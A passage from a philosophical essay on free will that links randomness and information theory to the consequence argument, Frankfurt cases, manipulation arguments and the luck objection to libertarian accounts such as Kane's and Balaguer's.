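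Even ingenious experiments can't distinguish an uninformed choice from a random one. An experimenter might offer the chooser a reward, show it what another chooser did, or plan each trial using the earlier results, but all of this belongs to H, so each outcome still contributes a factor of p or 1 − p. If the reward changed the chooser's behaviour, some signal would have reached it, and the chooser would not be uninformed.

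When p is one half, the choices will also almost certainly look random by all three definitions. No betting system has an expected gain on them at even odds. Every sequence of a given length is equally likely, so the probability that a program can shorten the record by ten digits or more is below one in 512. If the choices continued forever, they would pass all of Martin-Löf's tests with probability one.

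Someone could object to the first step by denying that free choices have probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physical analogue that uses Norton's dome. An experimenter repeatedly puts a ball on top of the dome, waits five seconds, and writes 1 if the ball has moved and 0 if it has not. Newton's laws allow every sequence of results and give none of them a probability. If free choices were like this, we could not calculate a likelihood ratio. But if someone's choices settled into picking one option a steady 70% of the time, the hypothesis of chance would explain this, whereas a hypothesis that allows every sequence equally would give no reason to expect it.

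### What a signal adds

Suppose now that the chooser receives a signal S before each trial. S is 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently each time, and the chooser matches it 75% of the time.

| | Chooser picks 1 | Chooser picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal is 1 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Signal is 0 | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Each column adds up to 50%, so the chooser still picks 1 half the time. To an observer who sees only the choices, they look like flips of a fair coin. Earlier choices don't help predict later ones either, because each signal is independent of the others.

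An observer who also has the signals can measure how much each choice reveals about them. The usual measure is mutual information, a form of the quantity I(x : y) that Kolmogorov discussed in 1965 in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition*. For each combination of signal and choice, one takes its actual probability and divides it by the probability it would have if the two were independent. The mutual information is the average of the base-2 logarithms of these ratios. Here independence would give each combination a probability of 25%. The ratio is therefore 1.5 when the choice matches the signal and 0.5 when it does not:

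0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.439 − 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits per trial

These ratios are also likelihood ratios. The odds that the choices follow the signal, rather than come from a coin that ignores it, are multiplied by 1.5 with each match and halved with each mismatch. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to about 10 bits, so at an average of 0.19 bits per trial, the evidence averages about 1,000 to 1 on the logarithmic scale after 53 trials. Individual runs vary a good deal. With 40 matches and 13 mismatches the odds are about 1,350 to 1, but with 36 and 17 they are only about 17 to 1.

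The same numbers describe a gambler's winnings. A gambler who knows S can bet half her money on a match each time, at even odds. Each win multiplies her money by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5, so 40 wins and 13 losses turn $1 into about $1,350. A gambler who doesn't know S has no betting system with an expected profit on the same choices.

If S alternated between 1 and 0, an observer could find the pattern without receiving S, because the chooser would pick 1 on 75% of the odd-numbered trials and 25% of the even-numbered ones. The choices therefore look like fair coin tosses to an observer without S only if S itself looks random to her.

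The 1,000 to 1 evidence supports the claim that the choices depend on the signal, but not that anyone is choosing. An engineer could build a device that detects S and uses a radioactive source to copy it with 75% probability. Its record would have the same probabilities as the chooser's. Information therefore makes it possible to distinguish a chooser from a coin unconnected to the signal, but not from a chance device like this one.

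### What the argument leaves open

An uninformed chooser's outcomes are independent of all earlier information, but that does not determine p, the probability of a 1. If p is 1, the chooser always does the same thing, and an observer would suspect a law of nature. For von Mises, the sequence 1111… counts as random with probability 1, because no rule for selecting terms can change the share of 1s. By Kolmogorov's definition, it is about as orderly as a sequence can be. In a passage quoted in the survey *Randomness*, Kolmogorov distinguished randomness proper, the absence of any regularity, from the stochastic randomness that probability theory studies.

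Less extreme preferences also leave some order in the record. If p is 0.7, a good code can shorten a record of a thousand choices to about 881 digits on average. An uninformed choice therefore looks like the toss of a coin that may be biased, even so biased that it always lands the same way.

The chooser's preference also cannot change over time. If it picks 1 half the time at first and 90% of the time a year later, something must have changed in between, perhaps a count of its past choices or the wear on one of its parts. That change is either a record of the past or a signal from outside, and we assumed that neither affects the chooser.

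An observer who does not know p may still mistake a fixed preference for memory. The urn that gains another ball of whichever colour is drawn has a 1/11 probability of giving ten white balls in a row. A chooser with no memory, whose p was set at random with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, has the same probability of giving ten 1s, because the average of p¹⁰ over those values is 1/11. Every other sequence also has the same probability under both processes, so a single run of outcomes cannot show whether the urn's kind of memory is at work. Restarting the process can help, because an urn reset to one ball of each colour may develop a different tendency, while the chooser keeps the same p.

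An informed choice can look random to someone who lacks the information. Suppose a spy sends a message by raising a blind for 1 and lowering it for 0. She and a colleague share a secret key, a list of fair coin tosses recorded as 1s and 0s, which they use only once. Each day she compares a digit of the message with a digit of the key, and sends 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. With the message 1011 and the key 0110, she sends 1101. To a neighbour watching the window, the movements look like fair coin tosses, because the probability of a raised blind is one half whatever the message is. Yet the spy has a reason for every movement, and her colleague can use the key to recover the whole message.

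In the derivation, H included every record and signal. A real observer has only some of them, and can at most find that an outcome does not depend on those she has checked. (With some quantum devices, experimenters can go further and certify, given certain assumptions, that nobody could have known the outcomes beforehand.)

Something isn't chance just because no observer can tell it from chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deterministic process, the baker's transformation, that can imitate a fair coin. In part of this process, a point's distance across a square is written in binary, as in 0.1011…, and at each step the first digit after the binary point drops off and the rest move up one place. The point is in the left half of the square when the first digit is 0 and in the right half when it is 1. A point that starts at 0.1011… is therefore on the right, then the left,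 then the right twice. The starting position fixes the whole record, yet for almost every starting position the record looks exactly like fair coin tosses.

*Quantum randomness and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2010) describes a particle as having freedom without control and calls its free will "simply pure randomness". That is a reasonable way to use the words, but the statistics do not require it. A likelihood ratio of 1 favors neither chance nor choice. Someone may still prefer chance because it is the simpler hypothesis and predicts just as much. That preference rests on a general principle about explanation, and no record of outcomes could confirm it.

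### Randomness and control

A record of choices that looks random may still come from an agent who was in control. In *Free will is compatible with randomness*, Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016) argue that whether an agent's choices are random is independent of whether she makes them freely. On their definition, a free choice requires at least two options that are really possible in the circumstances, and full control over which one the agent takes. They note that someone can deliberately toss a coin but cannot deliberately get heads, so she cannot freely choose to get heads.

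Their main argument considers how an agent might use a random generator. Suppose that Mia is deciding between tea and coffee, and the generator prints one or the other. There are four cases:

1. She runs the generator, ignores the result and decides for herself.
2. She treats the result as advice, and then decides whether to follow it.
3. She lets the result settle whether she will decide for herself or run the generator again and take whatever it prints.
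4. She takes the first result, whatever it is.

Mia has the final say in the first two cases but gives it up, or may do so, in the last two. She would give up just as much if she let a friend decide, even one with settled habits. Calude and colleagues conclude that handing over the decision may threaten her freedom, and that it makes no difference whether a friend or a generator receives it.

This supports one half of the independence claim. If Mia always follows the generator because she enjoys surprises, her drinks form a random sequence, yet she may have adopted the policy freely. The other half holds too. If a captor forces her to drink tea and coffee on alternate days, the sequence is perfectly orderly but she controls none of it, so we can't tell from a record of outcomes alone who controlled them.

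The argument is less effective against Hobart and Ayer. In all four cases, Mia can already control her decisions, and the generator is a tool she picks up. Critics of libertarianism worry about chance in the deciding itself, where there is no separate Mia to accept or reject the result. Calude and colleagues reply that critics have not explained how randomness takes control away. They add that the challenge from chance is not radically different from the challenge from determinism, since in both cases the choice seems to result from events beyond the agent's control. A critic can accept that comparison and conclude that neither kind of process gives anyone control.

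Calude and colleagues also reject arguments that rely on "pure" randomness, because every sequence contains some pattern. Any nine binary digits, for example, include three identical digits that are evenly spaced. This is a fair point about sequences, but Ayer asked whether it is an accident that a man chooses as he does. That question concerns how the choice comes about, and patterns in a long series of choices do not answer it.

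Their better point is that indeterminism does not by itself imply randomness in a sequence, or follow from it. One of their examples is the Omega number, the probability that a certain kind of computer will eventually stop when its program is generated by coin tosses. The computer's design fixes the digits of this number, yet no algorithm can compute them all, and they pass every one of Martin-Löf's tests. Conversely, a process that the past leaves open may happen to produce a regular sequence.

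An earlier version of the paper, *Free Will and Randomness* (Calude and Poznanović, 2014), went further. It relied crucially on the claim that "there are no random events in nature", and held that randomness is only a theoretical concept and cannot cause actions. The later paper relies mostly on the distinction between a random sequence and a chance process instead. It acknowledges that quantum mechanics has partly rehabilitated the idea of a chance process, but remains sceptical. It also makes its conclusion explicitly conditional, saying that free will is compatible with randomness only if free will is possible at all.

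## The argument since 1975 that free action needs an open future

Hobart and Ayer could grant that the past fixes every act and still say that people are often able to act differently. Hobart's smoker could have refrained, in the sense that he would have refrained if he had preferred to. Since the 1970s the main challenge to this position has been the consequence argument, which treats our acts as consequences of the remote past and the laws of nature, neither of which anyone controls.

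### The judge who kept his hand down

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), Peter van Inwagen built the argument around a judge who can spare a condemned man by raising his right hand at time T. Nobody has drugged or threatened the judge. He thinks the matter over calmly and keeps his hand down, and the man dies.

Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, P a complete description of the world at T, and L a statement of all the laws of physics.

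1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. If that is so, and he could have raised his hand, then he could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ and L entail P, then he could have made the joint statement "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have made "P₀ and L" false, he could have made L false.
6. He could not have made L false.
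7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Most of the later dispute concerns steps 5 and 6. Van Inwagen supported step 5 with the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and he never visits Alaska. If both parts are true, he can make the whole statement false only by going to Alaska, since he can do nothing about the Armada. For step 6, he imagined that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that physicists could build a machine to push protons past that speed and decide not to because of the expense. "Nothing travels faster than light" would then be true but not a law, because a statement that anyone is able to make false isn't a law, even if nobody ever does so.

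Hobart's sense of "could have" does not obviously show that the judge could have acted otherwise. Van Inwagen tried replacing each "could have" with "would have, if he had chosen to". Step 6 then becomes a denial that the judge would have falsified the laws if he had chosen to, and that denial still seems true. If one of the rewritten steps were false, van Inwagen would conclude that the rewriting had changed the meaning. A compatibilist may find that too convenient, although van Inwagen had argued for each step without assuming that the rewriting was wrong.

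### The transfer rule and the untossed coin

Van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) gave a more general version. It uses "N p" to mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. Rule α (alpha) states that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Rule β (beta), the transfer rule, allows this inference:

N p, and N (if p then q); therefore N q

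For example, if nobody has a choice about whether a volcano erupts tonight, or about whether an eruption would bury the village below, then nobody has a choice about whether it buries the village. With p as any truth at all, including one about what somebody does, the argument is:

1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if P₀ is true, then if L is true, p is true.
2. Nobody has a choice about that conditional (rule α).
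3. Nobody has a choice about P₀.
4. So nobody has a choice about whether, if L is true, p is true (rule β).
5. Nobody has a choice about L.
6. So nobody has a choice about p (rule β again).

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to rule β, which is reviewed in Hausmann's *How to Make Beta Better* (2025). Suppose that someone could have tossed a coin but did not. The coin did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a tossed coin land heads. The same goes for tails. But she had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it. Rules α and β together imply that if nobody has a choice about either of two truths, nobody has a choice about their combination. The coin example shows that this is wrong, and since rule α looks secure, rule β must be the one that fails.

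The example assumes there is no fact about how the untossed coin would have landed. If it would have landed heads, she could have done something that would have resulted in heads, and on one reading of "choice" she did have a choice about that. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) shows that rule β is valid on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals about what would have happened.

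Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that it might have been false. The truth that the coin did not land heads is not untouchable, because the coin might have landed heads if she had tossed it. The repaired rule has a short proof. An untouchable truth would still hold if anyone did any of the things they are able to do. If p and "if p then q" would both still hold, then q would too. Hausmann derives this formally from a few standard principles about conditionals. Philosophers still dispute whether the remote past and the laws are untouchable, and Pruss (2013), in *Incompatibilism proved*, urges them to argue about that instead of about transfer rules.

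Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that free action requires indeterminism, which might not be enough. Suppose an atom decays at noon and nothing in the past settled that it would. The argument doesn't apply to the decay, because the past and the laws don't entail it, but nobody had any choice about it either. If the judge's decision were undetermined, something more would still have to make it his, and according to the luck objection nothing could.

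### Lewis on breaking a law

The American philosopher David Lewis replied in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) by distinguishing two senses of being able to make a statement false. In the weak sense, a person can make a statement false if she can do something and the statement would be false if she did it, even if her act isn't what makes it false. In the strong sense, her act or something it caused must make the statement false.

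If determinism is true, then for the judge to have raised his hand, either the whole past or the laws would have had to be different. Lewis thought that the past would have been almost the same, but that shortly before the act some small event, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, would have broken one of the actual laws. Raising the hand would not have broken a law, and it could not have caused the breach, because the breach would have come first.

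In the weak sense, the judge could have made L false, so step 6 fails. In the strong sense he could not, but then step 5 fails. Raising his hand would have guaranteed that "P₀ and L" was false, because P₀ and L together rule out his raising it. It would not have guaranteed that L was false, because the laws allow judges to raise their hands after a different past. Šuster's *Arguing about Free Will* applies the distinction to the later version of the argument, where Lewis would deny that the laws are beyond anyone's choice in the weak sense, and would reject rule β in the strong sense. Since "untouchable" is close to the weak sense, Lewis could accept the repaired rule and deny that the laws are untouchable.

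Lewis has to reject a general principle that Pruss (2010) states in *Lewis on what we can do*: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. There are counterexamples to this principle, although it sounds plausible. Suppose Ruth never carries an umbrella unless it is already raining. In one natural sense, if she were carrying one now, it would be raining. But her ability to carry an umbrella doesn't enable her to make it rain.

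In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) imagines that the past and the laws of nature already settle at five o'clock that Tim will drink a third martini at 7:07. A compatibilist who thinks Tim is able to stop at two must credit him with an ability he will not use unless something causally impossible happens first. Van Inwagen compares this to the power to work miracles. He prefers the philosopher Carl Ginet's principle that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past".

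Van Inwagen also suggests how a compatibilist could answer. Suppose the past and the laws settle that a pane of glass will never break. The glass is still fragile, because it would break if a brick hit it, and in that case the past and the laws would not have settled that it never breaks. Tim's ability may be no more mysterious than the fragility of the glass.

Van Inwagen's other example is harder to dismiss. Someone who accepts both determinism and free will learns, perhaps from a time traveller, that she is going to answer "Yes" to an important question. Her best friend begs her to promise to say "No". She refuses because she believes only something causally impossible could lead her to say it. But if she is able to say "No", why can't she promise to? She could reply that to make an honest promise, she must expect to keep it, not just be able to keep it. A man who knows he will oversleep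 should not promise to be up at five, even if he is able to be.

In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) defends Lewis against the charge that free action in a deterministic world requires the power to perform miracles. But she thinks his view of laws leaves him unable to rule out such a power. Lewis took laws to be, roughly, the best summary of everything that happens, and such a summary does not obviously limit what anyone can do. Beebee's remedy is a broadly conditional account of ability, which incompatibilists tend to reject. In notes left at his death in 2001, Lewis proposed that someone can do something if no obstacle stands in the way. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain in *Nihil Obstat* that an obstacle is something that robustly prevents the act. Presumably a locked door would count but the state of the world in 1900 would not.

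The two sides disagree about which possibilities count when we ask what someone can do. Sekatskaya (2024) writes in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* that incompatibilists count only possible worlds with the same past and the same laws, while classical compatibilists also count worlds that differ slightly in the agent's psychological states. Van Inwagen doubts that anyone can settle the matter by proof and thinks philosophers can only weigh the drawbacks of each position.

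### Frankfurt's Jones and Black

The consequence argument concerns what people are able to do, so it threatens moral responsibility only if responsibility requires having been able to do otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, had already denied that it does. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something, say, steal a painting, but would prefer not to get involved. He watches for signs of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against stealing the painting, Black will make sure that he decides to steal it and does, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides to steal the painting for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

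Jones could not have avoided stealing the painting, yet he seems just as much to blame as if Black had not been there. According to Frankfurt, this is because Black's readiness to interfere played no part in the theft. Without Black, everything would have happened in the same way and for the same reasons. Frankfurt therefore proposed a narrower principle, which excuses a person only if he acted solely because he could not have done otherwise.

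One reply is that Jones still has a small alternative, which philosophers call a flicker of freedom. Uzquiano's *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that Black must rely on some earlier sign, and Jones could have given a different one. But if the sign is a twitch of the face, as Frankfurt suggested, it is hard to see how being able to twitch could make anyone responsible for a theft.

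Robert Kane and David Widerker argued that the twitch creates a dilemma. If its absence guarantees that Jones will decide to steal, then something before the decision settles it, and a libertarian will deny that the decision was free. If there is no guarantee, Jones might still decide not to steal, and Black would be too late to stop him. Frankfurt had noted that the twitch need not have a deterministic cause. The earlier history could then be undetermined, but the twitch or its absence would still settle what comes next.

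A different reply does not depend on the principle that Frankfurt attacked. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, imagines that Henry has promised to feed his cat but goes off to Camp David with the President, and the cat starves:

1. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done and did not do.
2. If he should have fed the cat, then "feed the cat" would have been the right advice to give him.
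3. It would have been the right advice only if he was able to feed the cat.
4. So if nobody has ever been able to act differently, nothing is anyone's fault.

We can now add a neurosurgeon, Nellie, who would have changed Henry's mind if he had decided to stay, but never needed to. According to van Inwagen, "feed the cat" is then no longer the right advice, and it isn't true that Henry should have stayed at home. This is consistent, but it has the unwelcome consequence that Nellie's plans remove Henry's duty to stay and feed the cat, even though she never touched him and he never heard of her.

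Some compatibilists think Frankfurt's strategy was a mistake. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* observes that after more than thirty years of debate, philosophers still disagreed about whether anyone had produced a real counterexample. But even a successful counterexample would not refute incompatibilism. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer points out that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt about Jones. Jones may be to blame even though Black left him no alternative, and determinism may still remove blame by affecting how the theft actually came about.

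### Being the source of an act

Source incompatibilists take that route. They hold that a free agent must be the source of her acts, and that she is not their source if causes beyond her control determine them. A standard argument for this view uses cases of manipulation. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom described four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons:

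1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, with the same result.
3. Plum's family and community trained him from childhood to reason that way.
4. Plum grew up normally in a world where determinism is true.

In every case Plum acts on his own desires, approves of them, and could respond to reasons. Most people would say he is not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between one case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the last case either.

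A compatibilist can look for a difference between the cases, or accept that Plum may be responsible even when neuroscientists manipulate him. Accepting this is less absurd than it sounds if Plum weighs reasons as well as an ordinary person does, though direct manipulation makes that hard to believe. Compatibilists who want to excuse him need to explain what the neuroscientists took away.

### Responding to reasons

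Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered such an account in a 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*. Their example is a learner driver in a car with two sets of controls. She steers right and the instructor does not intervene, but if she had done anything else, the instructor would have turned the car right. She could not have made the car go elsewhere, but she still guided it in a way that a passenger would not have.

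Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and it has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the act must respond to reasons. To test this, we keep the same kind of process in place and ask what would have happened if the reasons had been different. The agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and in at least one case where there is good reason to act differently, she must do so for that reason. Second, the process must be the agent's own, which depends on her history and on her coming to see herself as responsible for what it produces. Jones's deliberation can meet both conditions because Black's plan is not part of it.

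On this account, an act is the agent's own because the agent is sensitive to reasons and circumstances. This sensitivity requires access to information, which indeterminism does not supply. Suppose that half the patients in a training exercise have charts that warn of a penicillin allergy, in random order, and that a nurse gives penicillin exactly when the chart shows no warning. Each choice carries one bit of information about the patient's chart, even if determinism is true. If chance made her go wrong a quarter of the time, each choice would carry only about 0.19 bits. An atom's decay carries no information about the charts. A machine could also read the charts, so information alone does not make the nurse responsible. She must also understand the warning as a reason not to give the drug.

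Alfred Mele objected that responding to a reason in some case is too weak a requirement. In his example, Fred is so afraid of going out that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, but he would leave the house if it caught fire. Fred would respond to one strong reason, yet he hardly seems to blame for missing the wedding. Compatibilists could meet this objection by requiring that a person respond to a wider range of reasons.

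Pereboom's objection goes further, because if Plum has lived since childhood with the reasoning that his programmers or his community gave him, he may well regard it as his own. Fischer and Ravizza can excuse someone whose brain a neuroscientist has just altered, but they will find it harder to excuse Plum in the second case and blame him in the fourth. They could say that he is responsible in both cases, but an incompatibilist will answer that he didn't choose how he came to reason in either.

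### Dennett on the abilities worth having

Daniel Dennett went further than Lewis and doubted that it matters whether someone could have acted differently in *exactly* the same circumstances. His example in *Elbow Room* (1984) was Martin Luther, who traditionally is said to have declared when he broke with the Church of Rome, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Luther meant that his conscience left him no choice. He was not trying to escape blame, and people admire him for his stand.

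For Dennett, the abilities worth wanting are those that help people deal with a changing world, such as foreseeing harm, learning from mistakes and controlling themselves. Exactly the same circumstances never recur, so an ability to act differently in them would be of little use. A driver who has skidded on ice wants to know whether she can do better on the next icy road. He later argued that determinism does not make everything inevitable, since someone who sees a brick coming and ducks has avoided it, even if deterministic laws govern her eyes and muscles.

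Van Inwagen complains that Dennett treats the incompatibilists' conclusion as their premise. They started from the premise that responsibility requires having been *able* to do otherwise, and argued that this requires a different outcome to be possible in exactly the same circumstances. Pointing out that nobody needs such a possibility in daily life does not refute that argument.

Incompatibilists can also explain Luther's case. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver who is sent to 778 Dowling Street but goes to 78 Downing Street because methamphetamine has ruined his memory. The driver cannot remember the right address, but he is to blame because he took the drug voluntarily. If Luther freely formed his conscience over many years, he can likewise deserve credit for an act he could no longer avoid. On this account, he still needed open alternatives, but at an earlier time, when he was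 forming his conscience.

### List's open options

Christian List accepts that free agents need more than one option. In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), he argues that determinism in physics is compatible with openness at the level of agents, where we describe people as having beliefs, aims and choices.

Suppose Maria has stopped at a fork in a path. She wants to get home, believes both ways are equally long, and has not decided. Many brain states fit that description. From some of them, the laws of physics lead to her going left, and from others to her going right. Her psychological state therefore allows two continuations, even though her physical state allows only one. List thinks this openness is real and not just a result of our ignorance about her brain. Beliefs and options do not appear in fundamental physics, so he sees no reason to look there to find out what Maria can do.

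Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, argues that this view doesn't address the traditional problem and that determinism remains a worry. If Maria's brain was in state A, the past and the laws had already settled that she would go left, whatever description we use. Critics can also extend the consequence argument across levels. Nobody has a choice about the physical past or the physical laws, these fix every later physical fact, and the physical facts fix which way Maria walks. List would object to mixing talk of physical states with talk of what agents can do, but Maria has only one body, and it goes left. *No Easy Compatibilism* criticises List, Scott Sehon and Ned Markosian, who all look for new ways to show that determinism doesn't threaten free action.

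Openness of this kind is also very common. On the billiard table with a rounded obstacle, the quarter the ball is in now does not determine which quarter it will be in after 30 seconds, although its exact position and velocity do. At the level of quarters the ball has several possible futures, yet nobody thinks it is free. List's view does not commit him to calling it free, because he also requires that a free agent have aims and that her mental states cause what she does. The ball has no aims, and undetermined bounces would not give it any.

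## The objection that an undetermined choice is only luck

Even if the consequence argument is sound, an open future might not help anyone act freely. Van Inwagen, who has defended the argument for fifty years, also gave the best-known reason to doubt that undetermined acts can be free.

### Alice's thousand replays

In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), van Inwagen imagined that Alice is about to either tell the truth or lie, and nothing in the past settles which. God repeatedly returns the universe to just before her decision and lets it run again. In a passage quoted in *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism*, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after about a hundred runs, and has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after about a thousand. These results fit a fair coin well, since a thousand tosses usually give between about 484 and 516 heads.

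William James used a single rerun of his walk home to make an undetermined choice look harmless. A thousand reruns make it look like a coin toss:

1. Alice's decision is undetermined, so she tells the truth in some runs and lies in others.
2. Over many runs, the share of truths settles near some value, here one half.
3. So the next run has a 50% chance of ending in the truth, and which way it goes is a matter of chance.
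4. The original decision began from the same state as every replay, and later replays cannot change what it was like.
5. So the original decision was a matter of chance too, and Alice did not make it freely.

The outcome of run 1,001 looks like chance because every run starts with the same Alice, with the same memories, values and knowledge of the consequences of lying. Since none of these vary, they don't help predict which runs will end in a lie. Alice may be thoughtful and well informed, but across the replays her choices have the same statistics as an uninformed chooser's.

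The replays cannot show what she would do if her reasons were different. Suppose that in another situation a lie would get a friend fired, and that in replays of that situation she lies only 10% of the time. If the two situations were equally common, each of her choices would carry about 0.15 bits of information about which situation she was in, while a coin toss would carry none.

Step 2 is also open to doubt. The share of heads in a series of coin tosses settles down because every toss has the same probability of heads. Buchak points out in *Free Acts and Chance* that van Inwagen cannot assume that Alice's decision has a probability, because that is what he is trying to establish. The story is consistent with Alice lying in the first run, telling the truth in the next 9, lying in the next 90, telling the truth in the next 900, and so on. She would then have lied in 10% of the first 10 runs,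 91% of the first 100, 9.1% of the first 1,000 and 90.9% of the first 10,000, and the share of lies would never settle.

A libertarian could therefore hold that free acts have no probability beforehand. Physics may allow this, because the Born rule gives the probability of a result if someone makes a measurement, and Buchak cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that quantum mechanics gives no probability that anyone will make the measurement. But Buchak concedes that the position may be hard to defend for anyone who thinks decisions have ordinary descriptions in terms of microscopic events.

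Buchak's objection shows that an open choice need not be like a coin toss, but it does little to show that Alice controls her choice. Removing the probability does not add anything that makes her lie in one run and not in another. It also makes it harder to explain how her reasons affect her choice, because good reasons for honesty normally make honesty more likely, and they cannot do that if the act has no probability.

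### Three complaints about luck

Most libertarians accept the frequencies but deny that these reduce Alice's decision to chance. Whether the libertarians are right depends on what the critic means by luck.

The critic may mean that nothing explains the choice. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, quotes the philosopher Neil Levy on the case of Jane, who has strong reasons for a holiday in Hawaii and strong reasons for one in Colorado. In Levy's view, her reasons explain why she is choosing between these two places and will not end up in Afghanistan, but not why she picks Hawaii over Colorado.

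A different objection is that the agent has no control over which option she takes. Alfred Mele pictures a tiny roulette wheel in her head, with a segment for each possible decision and larger segments for more probable ones. A "neural ball" bounces around the wheel without her guidance, and its landing in a segment is her making that decision.

In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Derk Pereboom says event-causal libertarians hold that only events cause a decision. He objects that if those events leave two decisions open, nothing about the agent settles which one she makes.

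Each problem can arise without the others. In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) describes a shopper who wants tomato soup and finds ten identical cans on the shelf. She has no reason to take one can rather than another, but she still controls her hand. A hypnotist's instruction might explain why a man raised his left hand rather than his right, even though he had no control over the movement. And the agent can be missing even when nothing is left to chance. If beliefs and desires cause an intention, and the intention moves the body, the person seems to be only the place where these things happen. David Velleman raised this worry about event-causal theories of action in general, including deterministic ones.

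Saying that Alice is the source of her lie does little to answer the luck objection if she lies in some runs and not in others while everything about her stays the same. A reply is more helpful if it makes the outcome depend on her reasons.

### Kane's businesswoman

Robert Kane, an American philosopher, built a libertarian theory around decisions in which people feel torn. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault. She thinks she ought to stop and help, but she also badly wants to get to work on time. On Kane's account, the decision goes like this:

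1. She tries to make the moral choice despite her ambition, and at the same time tries to make the ambitious choice despite her conscience.
2. The conflict stirs up noise in her brain, which leaves it undetermined which effort will succeed.
3. Suppose she stops. She has then succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own, and the noise was an obstacle that she overcame.
4. If she had driven on, the same would have been true of her other effort.

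To support the third step, Kane describes a man who swings his arm down on a glass table, meaning to break it. Chance events in his nerves leave it undetermined whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying he was lucky. This is a good answer to Hobart, who compared an undetermined volition to the work of a freakish demon, because the businesswoman wanted to stop and was trying to.

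Pereboom's argument applies to the same decision. Suppose that her moral and selfish motives are equally strong, so that stopping and driving on each have a probability of one half. Her motives are the same whether she stops or drives on, so they do not settle which she does. If events such as her having these motives are the only causes, nothing else settles it either. She therefore lacks the control that moral responsibility requires. Pereboom adds that the motives need not be equal. If they made stopping 70% likely, they would still leave open whether she stopped.

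Kane can insist that the successful effort was the businesswoman's own, but that doesn't show she controlled which effort succeeded. The man trying to break the table makes only one effort, and it could fail. The businesswoman makes two, and one of them will succeed whichever way the noise goes. Similarly, someone who bets on both red and black at roulette will usually win one of the bets but has no control over the wheel.

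The businesswoman's stopping depends partly on her conscience, since without it she would have driven on. But once both motives are present, which one she acts on does not depend on either. Pereboom may be asking for too much here. He says an agent settles an action if certain of her reasons cause it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. The businesswoman seems to meet that condition. To deny that she settles anything, Pereboom needs the stricter requirement that something about her account for her stopping rather than driving on, which is close to Levy's complaint about explanation.

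Another objection to Kane's theory is that, if the businesswoman's efforts are physical processes, which effort succeeds depends partly on undetermined physical events, and she does not seem to control these. John Lemos has defended Kane against this objection, but Moore argues in *Lemos on the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* that the problem remains.

### Balaguer's choice between two pies

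Mark Balaguer does without the double effort. In his example, Ralph orders chocolate pie while feeling completely torn between chocolate and apple. Balaguer calls such a decision wholly undetermined if the two options are about equally probable at the moment of choice and nothing else significantly affects which one Ralph takes. An unconscious compulsion that made chocolate 80% likely would partly determine the choice. His argument runs:

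1. Ralph's choice was conscious, intentional and purposeful.
2. It came from his conscious reasons and thought, which caused it without determining it.
3. Nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought influenced which pie he chose.
4. So Ralph did it and nothing made him do it, which is enough for him to have been its author and to have controlled it.

In Balaguer's argument, indeterminacy rules out an outside influence that would have destroyed control, but does not itself produce control. Balaguer accepts that if Ralph's choice between two pies were replayed many times, Ralph would choose each pie in about half of the replays, but replies that Ralph makes the choice in every one. If quantum events settled the choice, they were parts of the decision and did not come before it. Balaguer considers it a scientific question whether people make wholly undetermined decisions, and thinks intuition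 has no more authority on it than on the number of planets orbiting Alpha Centauri.

Ralph has reasons for putting chocolate and apple pie on his list and leaving other desserts off it. But the definition requires that nothing earlier make a difference to which of the two pies he chooses, so he makes that choice as an uninformed chooser with p equal to one half. His orders as a whole would reflect his tastes, but his choices between those two pies would look like coin tosses.

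Balaguer can answer that this is not a defect. When the reasons are tied, there are no stronger reasons for the choice to follow, and it is rational to pick arbitrarily rather than go without. That seems right for a choice of pie, but it is harder to accept for the businesswoman, because people will praise her for stopping or blame her for driving on.

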